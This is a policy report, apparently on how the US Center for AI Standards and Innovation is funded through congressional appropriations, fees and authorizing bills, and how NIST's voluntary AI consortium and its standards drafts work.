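The UK's AI Security Institute has also measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber capability. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, two Chinese models that CAISI also assessed, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. These measurements help governments estimate how long they have to prepare before anyone can download a dangerous capability.

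### Pay is a separate limit

More money alone does not let a federal institute hire the people it wants. In NIST's request, a "Senior Cyber Offense Specialist" would earn at most $169,279. If an AI laboratory would pay the same person $500,000, an illustrative figure, closing the gap for 30 specialists would cost about $9.9 million a year, nearly all of CAISI's current appropriation.

Obernolte's bill would let the center pay up to 15 experts more than the federal pay scale allows. That would be almost half the staff at a budget of $20 million a year, with about 31 staff, but fewer than one in ten at $100 million. A sponsor who raises the budget should therefore also raise the cap or set it as a share of staff. Otherwise most of the larger institute's staff would be on ordinary federal pay, and contractors would do the most specialized work.

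### When more money would not help

The June 2026 order against Anthropic is the best argument that CAISI's main problem is not its budget. CAISI appears to have tested the restricted model only days before it went offline, and Chris Fall, then the center's head, reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. But according to Transformer, the decision came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and the evaluations seem to have had little influence on it. With ten times the budget, CAISI could have given the people making the decision a better report, but they would still have been free to ignore it.

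Access raises the same difficulty, because an appropriation cannot guarantee that a developer will consent to a test. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that with $20 million the center could do something like its present work, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

An institute can get access and influence without a statute if the people in charge want to listen to it, as the UK's has. In September 2026 the government made Jade Leung, the prime minister's AI adviser, vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to its AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). On November 30 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, read a parliamentary committee part of a letter from the institute warning that AI capabilities could outrun the ability to control them. He then set out four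 principles for AI, including independent checks on developers, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

But the UK institute has both money and access to the prime minister, so we can't tell from its record how much either would achieve alone. Finding vulnerabilities takes skilled staff and computing power, however well connected the director is. Increasing CAISI's funding from $10 million to about $30 million seems worthwhile even under the present arrangements, because CAISI can test open-weight models without permission and its measurement research helps other testers. The case for $100 million depends much more on whether developers must submit their models and whether officials must consider the results.

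NIST proposes to judge its $16 million increase by the number of testing reports CAISI publishes. But while the June halt to publication stands, Congress could pay for twice as many assessments without seeing any of them.

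## Getting the money through Congress

Federal money reaches CAISI's testers in several steps. Congress may first authorize the spending. It must then appropriate the money, and the committees that write the bill usually attach a report that divides the money up. Once the president signs the bill, the White House budget office releases the funds, and NIST hires people or signs contracts. The executive branch is legally required to follow some of these decisions but follows others only out of strong habit. CAISI's share of NIST's budget in fiscal 2026 was set by a decision of the second kind.

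### What binds the executive at each step

Congress has not passed a law specifically authorizing CAISI. It can still pay for the center out of NIST's ordinary budget, because NIST already has broad authority to do measurement research.

Trump signed the act containing the fiscal 2026 appropriation on January 23, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). The act gave NIST's research account about $1.25 billion. NIST may not spend more than that or use the money for anything outside the account's purpose, but a lump sum otherwise leaves the agency a good deal of choice.

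Congress tries to narrow the choice through report language. For fiscal 2026 it directed "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI research and measurement science, and "up to" $10 million of NIST's AI effort to CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*. The wording sets a minimum for NIST's AI work as a whole but only a maximum for CAISI. NIST could comply by giving CAISI $10 million of the $55 million, or by giving it $1 million and spending the remaining $54 million on other AI research.

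Even a floor has little legal force if it appears only in a committee report. The leading case, *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), arose after the Indian Health Service closed a program for disabled children in the Southwest. Congressional committees had discussed the program for years, but no statute required it. The Supreme Court held unanimously that committee reports about how to spend a lump-sum appropriation create no legal duty, and that judges could not review the agency's choice. An official who moved CAISI's $10 million to NIST's fire research could rely on the same ruling, provided the department followed the act's rules on notifying Congress.

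Agencies nevertheless follow most report language, because the same committees write the next year's bill. The Congressional Record's *Explanatory Statement Submitted by Mr. Cole* (2026), which accompanies a different fiscal 2026 spending act, says the House report's language "should be complied with" unless the statement provides otherwise. NIST seems to have followed its instructions closely. It puts its AI program at $56 million for fiscal 2026, just above the floor, and CAISI's base at $11 million, just above the ceiling. Rounding and an inflation adjustment could account for the extra million.

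When members of Congress want to bind an agency, they put the sum in the act itself. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2027* (2026), a fiscal 2027 spending bill that a committee approved in May, reserves "not less than $16,400,000" for enforcing trade rules against China. It also sets aside $274.6 million of NIST's research money for local projects that members chose. The committee's report lists the amount for each project in a table. The bill refers to that table, which would give it the force of law, and forbids NIST to transfer the money to any other purpose. The bill's paragraphs on NIST do not mention CAISI.

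After the president signs an appropriations bill, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) decides how much of its money an agency may use and when, often quarter by quarter. This step, called apportionment, is binding, and officials who spend faster than OMB allows violate the Antideficiency Act, just as they would by overspending the appropriation. The executive branch also reviews agencies' spending plans, which can be slow. NIST's plan was still under review on March 27, 2026, nearly six months into the fiscal year, according to Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2026), a presentation by two of the agency's officials.

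The law requires OMB to publish its apportionments. OMB took down the website where it posts them in March 2025 and restored it that August after losing in court. Outsiders can use the site to check whether OMB is holding back NIST's research money, but CAISI's share may not be visible because CAISI has no account of its own.

Finally, NIST has to *obligate* the money, which means making a legal commitment to spend it, such as a contract. Its AI program left roughly $13 million unobligated in fiscal 2025, but that money did not lapse, because Congress lets NIST keep its research money until it is spent. For fiscal 2026, NIST expected to use leftover money to obligate $70 million for AI, $14 million more than that year's appropriation.

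### A bigger budget with less for the laboratories

NIST's total budget rose by 60 percent between fiscal 2025 and fiscal 2026, but the funding for its own laboratories, which includes CAISI's share, fell. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* of June 2026, with manufacturing programs and building repairs added together.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request | 2027 House bill |
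|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's laboratories | 857.2 | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 |
| Members' local projects | 0 | 663.2 | 0 | 274.6 |
| Manufacturing programs and building repairs | 299.8 | 340.0 | 124.8 | 299.8 |
| Total | 1,157.0 | 1,847.1 | 854.0 | 1,299.8 |

Members' projects, also called earmarks, took $663 million of the $690 million increase. NIST passes this money to recipients outside the agency for research or buildings. Repairs to NIST's own buildings gained $40 million, but its laboratories lost $13 million, so the larger total doesn't show that Congress was investing in AI testing.

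Because the laboratory total fell, the floor for AI had to come out of other research. NIST's AI program gained $5 million in fiscal 2026, and its quantum and biotechnology programs gained more. Core metrology, the work on units and calibration that industry has relied on for a century, fell from $388.8 million to $332.0 million. So CAISI competes with other parts of its own agency, and more so as its budget grows. Writing CAISI's money into the text of the act would fix its share for a given year, but the committee would still have the same total to divide.

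### Fiscal 2027

The administration's request for fiscal 2027 sharpens this conflict. It would pair CAISI's increase to $27 million with a cut of about $115 million to the laboratories as a whole. Fundamental metrology would lose $53 million, quantum science $30 million and biotechnology $20 million. (Gates and Szakal's June slides give CAISI $28 million. They appear to count the increase from the enacted 2026 level, and the formal request counts it from a base already adjusted for inflation.)

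Supporters of the center made their case to House appropriators in April. The *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) calls NIST a "trusted and impartial leader" in standards and ties the money to the administration's own AI Action Plan. That is probably the right argument when the president's party controls the committee and the president has already asked for the increase.

The House committee reported its bill on May 15. It rejected some of the administration's cuts, notably the plan to end federal support for a manufacturing program, but gave the laboratories less than the administration had requested. NIST research outside members' projects would get $725 million, which is $119 million below the 2026 level, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*. If NIST carried out the administration's whole $73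 million plan for AI within that sum, AI would account for 10 percent of the laboratory money, up from under 7 percent in 2026. The bill's text doesn't require NIST to carry out the plan, and any instruction about CAISI in the accompanying House report, number 119-652, would carry only the usual weight of report language.

The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its version much later, on November 12, six weeks after the fiscal year had begun, though its draft bill still bore a June date. The committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists AI among the research fields the committee supports at NIST and two other science agencies. After the release, the two chambers still had to agree on a single text.

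Such delays have become normal. When Congress misses the October 1 deadline, it usually passes a stopgap law called a continuing resolution, which keeps agencies running at roughly the previous year's rate and normally forbids them to start anything new. If it fails to pass even that, agencies without other money have to suspend most of their work. In fiscal 2026, a record 43-day shutdown ended with a stopgap that ran to January 30, according to COSSA's *Analysis of the Final FY 2026 CJS Appropriations Bills* (2026), and the full-year act became law only a week before the stopgap expired.

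A stopgap does little harm to a program with a flat budget, but it is hard on one that Congress means to expand. Suppose Congress plans to raise CAISI's budget from $10 million to $27 million but passes the act four months late. CAISI would spend about $3.3 million in those months and have $23.7 million left for the other eight. Its monthly spending would have to jump from $0.8 million to $3 million, and NIST could not recruit 34 specialists that quickly. It could carry the unspent money into the next year, but appropriators might then conclude from the balance that CAISI had asked for too much.

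### H.R. 9363 and the value of an authorized sum

Obernolte's bill, H.R. 9363, would at least write a funding level into law, but its dates are inconsistent. As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) authorizes $20 million a year for six fiscal years, through 2032, yet ends the center's legal authority five years after enactment.

If the president signed the bill on January 1, 2027, the authority would expire on January 1, 2032, three months into the last fiscal year with authorized money. Signing later would delay the expiry, but part of fiscal 2027 would already have passed. The drafters could solve the problem by ending the authority on September 30, 2032, the last day of fiscal 2032.

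The center could survive the expiry, because Congress often funds programs whose authorizations have lapsed, and the Commerce Department could keep CAISI going as an administrative unit, as it does now. But the special pay for technical experts and the confidentiality rules for company data are in the same section of the bill and would expire with it. A developer deciding in 2031 whether to hand over a model might want to know whether its confidential data would still be protected the following year.

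Before approving the bill in June, the House science committee replaced the introduced text with a substitute from Obernolte. The committee's record describes the substitute's changes as "conforming and technical", so the mismatch in dates probably survived. Obernolte withdrew his $100 million amendment, and Lofgren withdrew an amendment on appropriations and the repayment of loans. That issue matters because the institute has been funded partly by a loan.

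The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, a Texas Republican, also wanted a higher figure. But Roll Call reported that he asked members to authorize CAISI "in a manner that does not undermine future progress on the bill" and promised to work on the number later. Obernolte expected to have a better estimate by the time the bill was ready for the House floor.

An authorization doesn't oblige Congress to appropriate any money, but it can limit how much Congress appropriates. House rules let a member object to an appropriation that exceeds the authorized amount. The House often waives the rule, but supporters would have to win the waiver. The administration has requested $27 million for CAISI, while H.R. 9363 would authorize $20 million. If the bill passed unchanged, an opponent could use the rule against the president's request. Authorizing "such sums as may be necessary" would avoid this, but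 it wouldn't show appropriators how much the center needs. Obernolte's $100 million would leave ample room for the request.

The bill would also require the Commerce Secretary to report the center's budget, goals and staffing gaps each year to the House science committee and the Senate Commerce Committee, but neither committee decides the appropriation. A sponsor could easily add the two appropriations committees as well.

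Congress can authorize a budget for NIST without providing the money. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 appropriated about $50 billion for semiconductor programs at the Commerce Department, and NIST received money to run them. The act also authorized budgets for NIST's laboratories that would rise every year through fiscal 2027, but it did not appropriate the money for them. The laboratories got $857.2 million in 2024, the same in 2025 and $843.9 million in 2026, before adjusting for inflation. For 2027, the administration requested $729.2 million, 15 percent less than the laboratories got in 2024.

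### When the executive withholds the money

Even if Congress appropriates the full amount on time, the president might refuse to spend it. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 lets a president withhold funds for 45 days of congressional session while Congress considers his request to rescind them. If Congress does not agree, he must release the money. He may also delay spending for a few reasons, such as saving money through greater efficiency, but not because he dislikes the policy.

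The second Trump administration has tested these limits. In July 2025 Congress approved its request to cancel about $9 billion, mostly foreign aid. In late August the president proposed to cancel another $4.9 billion of foreign aid, so close to the end of the fiscal year that the money would expire before the 45 days ran out. Critics call this a *pocket rescission*. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, considers it illegal. In a short order that September, the Supreme Court let the administration keep withholding about $4 billion while the litigation went on. The Court said the government had made a sufficient showing that the 1974 act prevents the aid groups from suing in the way they had. The head of GAO can sue, but almost never has.

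CAISI has some protection from this tactic because NIST's research money does not expire at the end of the year, so delaying until then would not cancel it. But the lack of a deadline also means that an administration could leave the money unspent for years and call the delay planning. Outsiders would find it hard to tell this from the ordinary slowness of a small agency that struggles to hire.

A more basic weakness is that the administration could deny CAISI money without impounding any. The impoundment law protects only the amounts that Congress has written into the act. The 2026 act gave NIST a lump sum, and the report gave CAISI "up to" $10 million of it. NIST could therefore spend the whole sum on other research without withholding any of its appropriation, and GAO would have nothing to object to.

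This danger is remote for now because the administration wants a larger CAISI. But its interest could fade, and the center's relations with the White House have not been easy. Appropriators who worry about delay can write deadlines into the act. The Senate committee's statement describes a provision to make sure the Justice Department pays out its grants in a "timely, orderly, and predictable manner". With a similar clause for NIST, Congress could point to a clear violation if the money were delayed.

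### Money that does not depend on the annual bill

Congress could instead write permanent funding into the law that establishes the institute. This *mandatory spending* would continue without an annual vote, so the institute would keep its budget when appropriations are late and could plan several years ahead. But Congress's budget rules generally require a sponsor to offset new mandatory spending with savings or revenue, and appropriators dislike losing control. They could reasonably argue that an institute whose work changes as fast as AI does should have to justify its budget each year.

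Permanent funding protected the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) from hostile appropriators for over a decade, but not from its own director or from a congressional majority willing to change the law. The bureau draws its budget from the Federal Reserve, up to a legal limit, and the Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 2024. In February 2025 the bureau's acting director, Russell Vought, told the Federal Reserve that it needed no more money for the coming quarter. A few months later Congress cut the limit nearly in half.

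Congress can also fund several years at once through an *advance appropriation*, in which one act provides separate sums for future years. NIST's research money already stays available until NIST spends it, but each new installment needs a new act. The Congressional Research Service reports that agencies covered by the same spending bill as NIST had $1.391 billion in advance appropriations in fiscal 2026, from laws on infrastructure and gun violence passed in 2021 and 2022. Five annual installments of $27 million for CAISI would come to $135 million. Later Congresses would have to vote to cancel them, whereas today they can cut CAISI by doing nothing. This is the most useful of the alternatives for research programs and hiring, and it needs no new powers for the center.

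### Charging the companies

The draft Great American AI Act would charge fees to large frontier developers, while H.R. 9363 relies entirely on appropriations. The best-known American precedent for such fees is at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In the 1980s and early 1990s, drug companies often waited two years or more for a decision on a new medicine, partly because the agency had too few reviewers. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that fund additional reviewers. A company now pays more than $4 million when it submits a full application for a new drug, and an annual fee for each product it already sells. In return, the FDA commits to targets, such as acting on 90 percent of standard applications within a set number of months.

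The law has some safeguards that a drafter could copy. It expires every five years, so Congress has to review the arrangement. The FDA may collect the fees only if Congress keeps its own spending on drug review above a minimum level, which stops appropriators from replacing public money with industry fees. Most of the revenue comes from the annual fees, so the agency's income does not vary too much with the number of applications.

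But drug companies pay the FDA's fees because they cannot sell a new medicine without its approval. AI developers can release a model without involving CAISI, so if the center charged for voluntary tests, some would decline them, probably starting with those that have the most to hide. If an institute needed $15 million a year from five developers, each would pay $3 million. If one left, the other four would each have to pay $3.75 million, which would give them another reason to leave.

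A workable fee therefore has to apply to developers whether or not they submit a model, such as every company above a revenue or computing threshold. Only a statute can impose that, and the companies will reasonably ask what they get for it. Companies that paid FDA fees got faster decisions, but an AI developer that doesn't need a decision would get less in return. It would still benefit from better shared test methods, and the levy would solve the free-rider problem. A flat fee of $3 million would be trivial for the largest developers and painful for a new one, so the amount should probably rise with revenue.

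Fee funding also leaves Congress with more control than its supporters sometimes expect. The House's 2027 spending bill gives the Patent and Trademark Office $5.16 billion, which its fees should cover in full. If the office collects less, its budget shrinks to match. Anything extra goes into a reserve fund, and the office has to send Congress a plan before spending from it. The FDA also needs an annual act before it can collect and spend its fees. During the 2025 shutdown, it could not accept new drug applications that required a fee. So a fee-funded CAISI would still be disrupted when Congress was late in passing spending bills, unless the statute also let it spend the fees without further approval.

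An agency that depends on fees may become anxious to please the companies that pay them. The risk is greater with a handful of AI developers than with hundreds of drug companies, because losing one payer would sharply reduce the budget. Keeping at least half the funding public would lower this risk.

Charging other federal agencies would be much easier for CAISI. The House bill requires the Commerce Secretary to charge agencies for the department's work managing the radio spectrum, and lets the department keep the proceeds until it spends them. If CAISI could charge agencies for helping them evaluate the models they buy, its income would grow with demand for that work, and no developer would have to agree. The amounts would probably be small at first, and agencies with tight budgets might skip an evaluation to save the fee.

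For a body that costs $10 million to $30 million a year, the easiest improvement is a clause in NIST's paragraph of the next spending act that legally requires NIST to reserve "not less than" a stated sum for CAISI. This would not need an authorizing statute, a new tax or agreement about what the center should be able to compel. But supporters would have to win the clause again every year, and unless Congress raised NIST's total budget, the money would come from another NIST laboratory.

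## Setting up and running a voluntary consortium

An institute with $10 million a year can employ only a handful of the people who know how to test an AI model. Most of the others work for companies and universities, and a consortium lets a government agency use some of their time without hiring them. NIST founded the AI Safety Institute Consortium in 2023 and renamed it the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium in May 2026.

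### From public notice to working groups

The consortium began on November 2, 2023, when NIST published *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023) in the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal. The notice invited organizations to send a letter of interest describing the role they wanted, their expertise, and the products, data or models they could supply. NIST would choose from the complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis.

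More than 600 letters arrived by mid-January, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023). On February 8, 2024, fourteen weeks after the notice, NIST announced that the consortium was launching with about 200 members.

Admitting members in the order they apply is quick and makes favoritism harder to allege. But it gives an advantage to large companies, which have staff who read the Federal Register, over small charities, which usually don't. An agency that wanted a balanced membership could reserve places for different kinds of organization.

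NIST now screens all applicants. Foreign organizations may apply but individuals may not, according to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*. Each organization that NIST selects must sign a CRADA, the same kind of research contract that OpenMined has, though bodies that cannot legally sign one may get a separate agreement. The contract must name everyone who will take part, however informally, and a new team member must wait until NIST has returned a signed amendment. This gives NIST control over who takes part, but it could delay a group for weeks if a key engineer changes jobs.

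The members then work in groups. NIST announced six in May 2026:

- One is drafting a standard on how to test and evaluate AI systems.
- Another is developing tools for assessing AI's risks and impacts, for use in a NIST program called ARIA.
- A group on evaluation methods is identifying open questions in the science of testing.
- BENGAL, run with the intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, studies problems such as misinformation and leaks of sensitive information from language models.
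- A documentation group is writing templates for describing datasets, models and tests.
- The chemical and biological security group, which NIST is restarting, will share methods for measuring those risks.

### What a CRADA allows

The terms are in section 3710a of title 15 of the U.S. Code, which Congress enacted in 1986. A federal laboratory may contribute staff, services, facilities, equipment and intellectual property. The outside partner may contribute all of these and money, but the laboratory may not give money to the partner.

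The law gives no reason for this one-way rule, but it probably exists because agencies can already pay outsiders through procurement contracts and grants, which have rules on competition and accounting. A laboratory that could send cash through a CRADA could avoid those rules. If NIST wants to pay a small nonprofit for its time in a working group, it needs a separate grant or contract.

The laboratory can use a partner's money to hire people for the joint project, and those people don't count toward the agency's staffing limit. For an institute under a hiring cap, this exemption could matter more than the money. But companies would then be paying the salaries of government testers, which creates conflicts of interest.

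Ownership of an invention depends on who made it. If a partner's employee made it alone, the partner can keep it but normally gives the government a free, permanent license to use it. If a laboratory employee made or helped make it, the laboratory must offer the partner the option of an exclusive license in an agreed field of use, and the government again keeps a free license. The government can require the partner to license the invention to others, but only in exceptional circumstances, such as to meet health or safety needs.

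Congress wrote these rules with patents in mind, but an AI consortium mostly produces test questions, software and guidance. The statute's patent clauses don't determine who may publish a benchmark or when, so the consortium's contract should specify both.

The confidentiality rules matter more to AI companies. The laboratory may not disclose trade secrets or confidential business information that it gets from a partner, with no time limit. If the joint work produces information that would have been a trade secret had it come from the partner, the laboratory may withhold it for up to five years. A 2021 amendment raises the limit to 30 years for technologies, including nuclear technology, that may need that long to reach the market.

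If a developer and NIST jointly measured how well a model finds software vulnerabilities and finished in January 2027, NIST could withhold qualifying results until January 2032, by which time the model would be obsolete. Five years is ample protection for the company, but it may amount to permanent secrecy for the public. The Young-Cantwell bill, the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), would go further by exempting anything a company deemed confidential from public-records requests, with no expiry date.

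### Members and status in late 2026

NIST's notices and FAQs mention no membership fee, although the CRADA statute would allow one. Members contribute in kind by supplying expertise, models or data, computing infrastructure, or meeting rooms.

The consortium eventually included more than 280 organizations, according to NIST (2026). But NIST's member list, updated October 20, 2026, has 190 entries, and at least three universities appear twice. Existing members had to sign an amendment accepting the new scope, so some may have declined or not yet signed.

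By a rough count, half the entries are companies and about 40 are universities. Most of the rest are trade associations, research institutes and advocacy groups. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceXAI are members. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency is the only other federal agency listed.

The membership has changed since the launch. The inaugural list from NIST (2024) included the AFL-CIO's technology institute, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Data & Society, UnidosUS and the education fund of the Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition. None of them is on the October list. Boeing, Lockheed Martin, RTX and General Dynamics' technology arm have joined since the first list, but so have Black in AI and the World Privacy Forum. NIST doesn't explain the departures. Some groups may have disliked the new direction, and others may have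 had no staff to spare.

NIST has changed the consortium's direction. In 2023 it asked for expertise in 17 areas, but its application page, updated in October 2026, lists 11. NIST dropped seven areas, including safety, fairness and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), and added security vulnerabilities.

NIST expected the consortium's work to "resume in earnest in August 2026", which implies that much of it had stopped. The agency still accepts applications and plans to review them about twice a year.

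### What it has produced

There is little public record of the consortium's work. When it reappeared in May 2026, NIST had not published records of its meetings, goals or accomplishments, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. SIIA, a member, said in an endorsement published by Sen. Todd Young that CAISI had "already broken ground" by collaborating through the consortium, but it did not name a product.

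NIST promised in its 2023 notice that the work would be "open and transparent". The current application page repeats that sentence almost exactly but omits those words, and it says members will receive the complete list of activities, goals and outcomes. The public can find out that a group on biological security exists, but perhaps not what it has achieved.

NIST has published plenty of guidance since the launch, some of it on the consortium's founding tasks. In 2024 it issued a report on identifying AI-generated content and a draft on managing the misuse of powerful models. The public could comment on both, so outsiders can't tell which passages came from consortium members.

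The clearest documented link is to NIST's "zero drafts", which are proposals for standards that NIST writes and then hands to a standards body. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026), the consortium is one of four sources of input. The others are email, listening sessions that outside groups organize, and a committee of federal agencies. The available results are:

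| Date | Result |
|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Outline of a standard on testing and evaluating AI |
| September 2025 | Outline of a standard on documenting datasets and models |
| July 2026 | First full draft of the documentation standard |

At the end of July 2026, the testing standard was still an outline. So outsiders can identify only one full draft and two outlines that the consortium contributed to, and nobody outside NIST can measure how much it contributed. That is little visible output for two and a half years and more than 280 members. The members may also have given valuable advice that was never published, particularly on biological weapons. But a legislator who wants to copy the model has little evidence that it works.

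### How a draft becomes an international standard

The documentation draft shows how long it takes to reach a consensus standard. NIST announced the zero drafts project in March 2025 because people kept telling it that AI standards should be developed faster and with a wider range of experts. Standards bodies have trouble doing both because each additional participant also has to agree.

NIST first asked which topics to tackle and chose two of its four candidates, setting aside terminology for AI systems and measures against the risks of synthetic content. On September 12, 2025, it released an outline for the documentation standard, with comments due by October 17, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology opened consultation for proposed zero draft*. The full draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz,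 2026), followed in July 2026 and covers what a developer should tell the public about a model or dataset. NIST accepted comments until September 16 for a revision that may be the last.

NIST then plans to submit the document to INCITS/AI, the American committee on AI standards, which can propose it to the joint AI committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission. After that, according to the *Extended Outline* (2025), NIST doesn't expect to maintain the document and will have no more influence over the result than a typical contributor. The international committee can rewrite the draft or reject it.

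The following times come from NIST's own dates and, for the ISO stages, from training slides by Norway's standards body, Standard Norge's *Opplæringstrinn II*.

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| NIST chooses topics and writes an outline | 6 months |
| Public comments on the outline | 5 weeks |
| NIST writes the full draft | About 9 months |
| Public comments on the draft | At least 6 weeks |
| National bodies vote on starting an ISO project | 12 weeks, or 8 if shortened |
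| Experts write a committee draft and the committee votes | Up to about 2 years; can be skipped |
| ISO translates the draft, then all national bodies vote | 8 weeks, then 12 weeks |
| Final vote, if needed | 8 weeks |

ISO takes between nine months and three years to publish a standard after its members vote to start the project. If NIST's draft reached ISO in January 2027 and the members approved a project that April, the standard would appear between January 2028 and April 2030, roughly three to five years after NIST announced the zero drafts project. This doesn't count any time the American committee needs.

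A thorough zero draft could save much of this time, because the fastest route goes straight from the project vote to the vote of all national bodies. According to ISO, the draft still needs the support of two-thirds of the countries participating in the committee, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be negative. If 40 countries vote, 11 can defeat a draft that the other 29 support.

In the UK institute's figures, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every five months. If that continues, it will grow about a hundredfold between March 2025 and January 2028, the earliest publication date in this example, and a standard for a specific cyber test would be useless by then. A standard on what information to publish about a model stays useful much longer, so documentation was a sensible choice for the pilot. A consortium working on fast-moving subjects should publish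 its own guidance and send only the stable parts to ISO.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Companies can also form a consortium without the government. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The forum is a nonprofit with its own staff. Only companies that build the most capable models can join, whereas NIST's consortium also admits banks, hospitals and the New York Public Library.

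The member companies pay the forum's running costs. They and several philanthropists also funded a separate grant program, the AI Safety Fund, which started in October 2023 with more than $10 million. That one-time sum was about as large as CAISI's annual appropriation.

The forum has published a series of papers on how its members test for dangerous capabilities and what safeguards they use. In March 2025 it announced an agreement under which members share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. Six companies with similar secrets can agree on how to protect them. A larger body would struggle to share this information, because a developer would be reckless to describe an unpatched weakness to 190 organizations.

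Outsiders can judge the forum by its papers and grants, unlike most of the NIST consortium's work. They know less about what the forum leaves out. Its members decide what to study and publish, and no university, union or government agency has a vote. If a finding embarrassed all six companies, none of them would have an obvious reason to back it.

The forum is also a member of NIST's consortium, and this may be the best arrangement. Developers can settle technical details among themselves, then bring a draft to a body where other people can object. This only works if those people have the time and knowledge to object.

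### The case for a consortium

Speed is the strongest argument for a voluntary consortium. NIST used its existing powers to get its consortium running in fourteen weeks. It could also change the consortium's scope in 2026 without asking Congress, although this flexibility also makes it easy for a government to neglect a consortium.

A consortium also gives NIST access to people whom a federal salary would not attract, because an AI laboratory may lend it an engineer for a day a month. Such engineers know which tests break when a model uses tools, or how long a safety evaluation takes before a launch, things the agency's own staff might take months to learn.

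Members' labor costs taxpayers little. If each of the roughly 187 distinct members gave a tenth of one employee's time, NIST would have the equivalent of almost 19 full-time people, more than the 16 staff that CAISI's $10 million would support. But this comparison overstates the consortium's value, because NIST cannot direct those people, and its own staff have to organize the meetings, write up the results and amend the contracts.

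Finally, companies may be more willing to follow guidance they helped write. Standards bodies have cited NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023, in their own standards. NIST wrote the framework with extensive outside input but before the consortium existed, so this example is better evidence for open consultation than for formal membership.

Economic theory also offers some support for a consortium. *Coordination Through Committees and Markets* (Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner, 1988) compares firms that negotiate a common standard in a committee with firms that each launch a product and hope that others follow. In its model, the committee is slower but more likely to end with everyone using the same standard, and on balance it does better. That is a good argument for having a committee decide how to report test results, where most of the benefit comes from compatibility.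 It is less persuasive for having a committee set a safety threshold, because the firms might all agree on one that is too low.

### How a consortium fails

When all members must agree, they tend to settle on terms that none of them objects to. NIST's outline for the testing standard is a general framework in which each organization sets its own requirements and objectives, and NIST says it will not focus on specific methods. For the documentation draft, NIST considered a third subject, whole AI systems, but dropped it. The draft also lists items that developers "should or could" publish. These choices may have other explanations, since NIST wanted to avoid duplicating existing standards and considers some subjects, such as test datasets, too immature to standardize. But a company could probably comply with documents like these without changing much of what it does.

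The best way to detect dilution is to compare successive drafts. If a numerical threshold turns into "appropriate" testing, or a "should" becomes a "could", readers can ask who requested the change. They can check the comments sent to NIST on the zero drafts, which become part of the public record, but not what members say in their task groups.

Disagreement can also slow a group until its work no longer matters. Timothy Simcoe, in *Standard Setting Committees* (2012), studied the Internet Engineering Task Force, the open body that writes many of the internet's technical standards. Its committees took much longer to reach agreement in 2003 than in 1993. Simcoe linked the slowdown to the commercialization of the internet, which gave participants more money to fight over. Documents that only provided information were a useful comparison because they had less commercial value, which gave participants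 less to argue about. By this reasoning, AI companies will cooperate much more readily on a glossary than on a test that ranks their products.

In 2011 the World Wide Web Consortium formed a working group on "Do Not Track", a setting to let users tell websites not to follow them, but the group stalled. Advertisers, browser makers and privacy advocates could not agree on what a website had to do when it received the signal, and the main advertising alliance walked out in 2013. The group closed in January 2019 without a final standard because too few companies had adopted its work. Missed deadlines and repeated arguments over the definition of "tracking" had been warning signs for years.

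ISO protects against this by setting limit dates for its projects. A committee that misses one must act or eventually lose the project. NIST's public descriptions of its six task groups include no deadlines. Adding them would take little effort and make it easy to spot a group that kept missing them.

Large members can dominate a consortium without breaking any rules. Suppose following one task group takes a fifth of a $200,000 employee's time, or $40,000 a year. Joining all six would cost $240,000, a negligible amount for Microsoft but 8 percent of a nonprofit's $3 million budget. NIST can't correct this imbalance through the consortium itself, because it can't pay outside partners under a CRADA.

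Firms also gain influence through their ties outside the meetings. Aija Leiponen's *Competing Through Cooperation* (2008), a study of the committees that write mobile-phone standards, found that firms were better able to contribute to new specifications when they belonged to other industry consortia and had more connections to their peers. A company with staff in the Frontier Model Forum, at ISO and in NIST's task groups would probably have the same advantage. NIST treats such politics as normal, and its March 2026 slides advise people who want to take part in AI standards to "help form coalitions to push back on ill-founded work".

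A membership list alone doesn't show who dominates a group. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, reported in *Bias baked in* (2025) that companies and consultancies supplied more than half the members of Europe's main AI standards committee. But some company engineers argue for strict tests, and a university member may never attend. Records of who edited each draft, who came to meetings and whose amendments the group accepted would be more informative, but NIST publishes none of these for the consortium.

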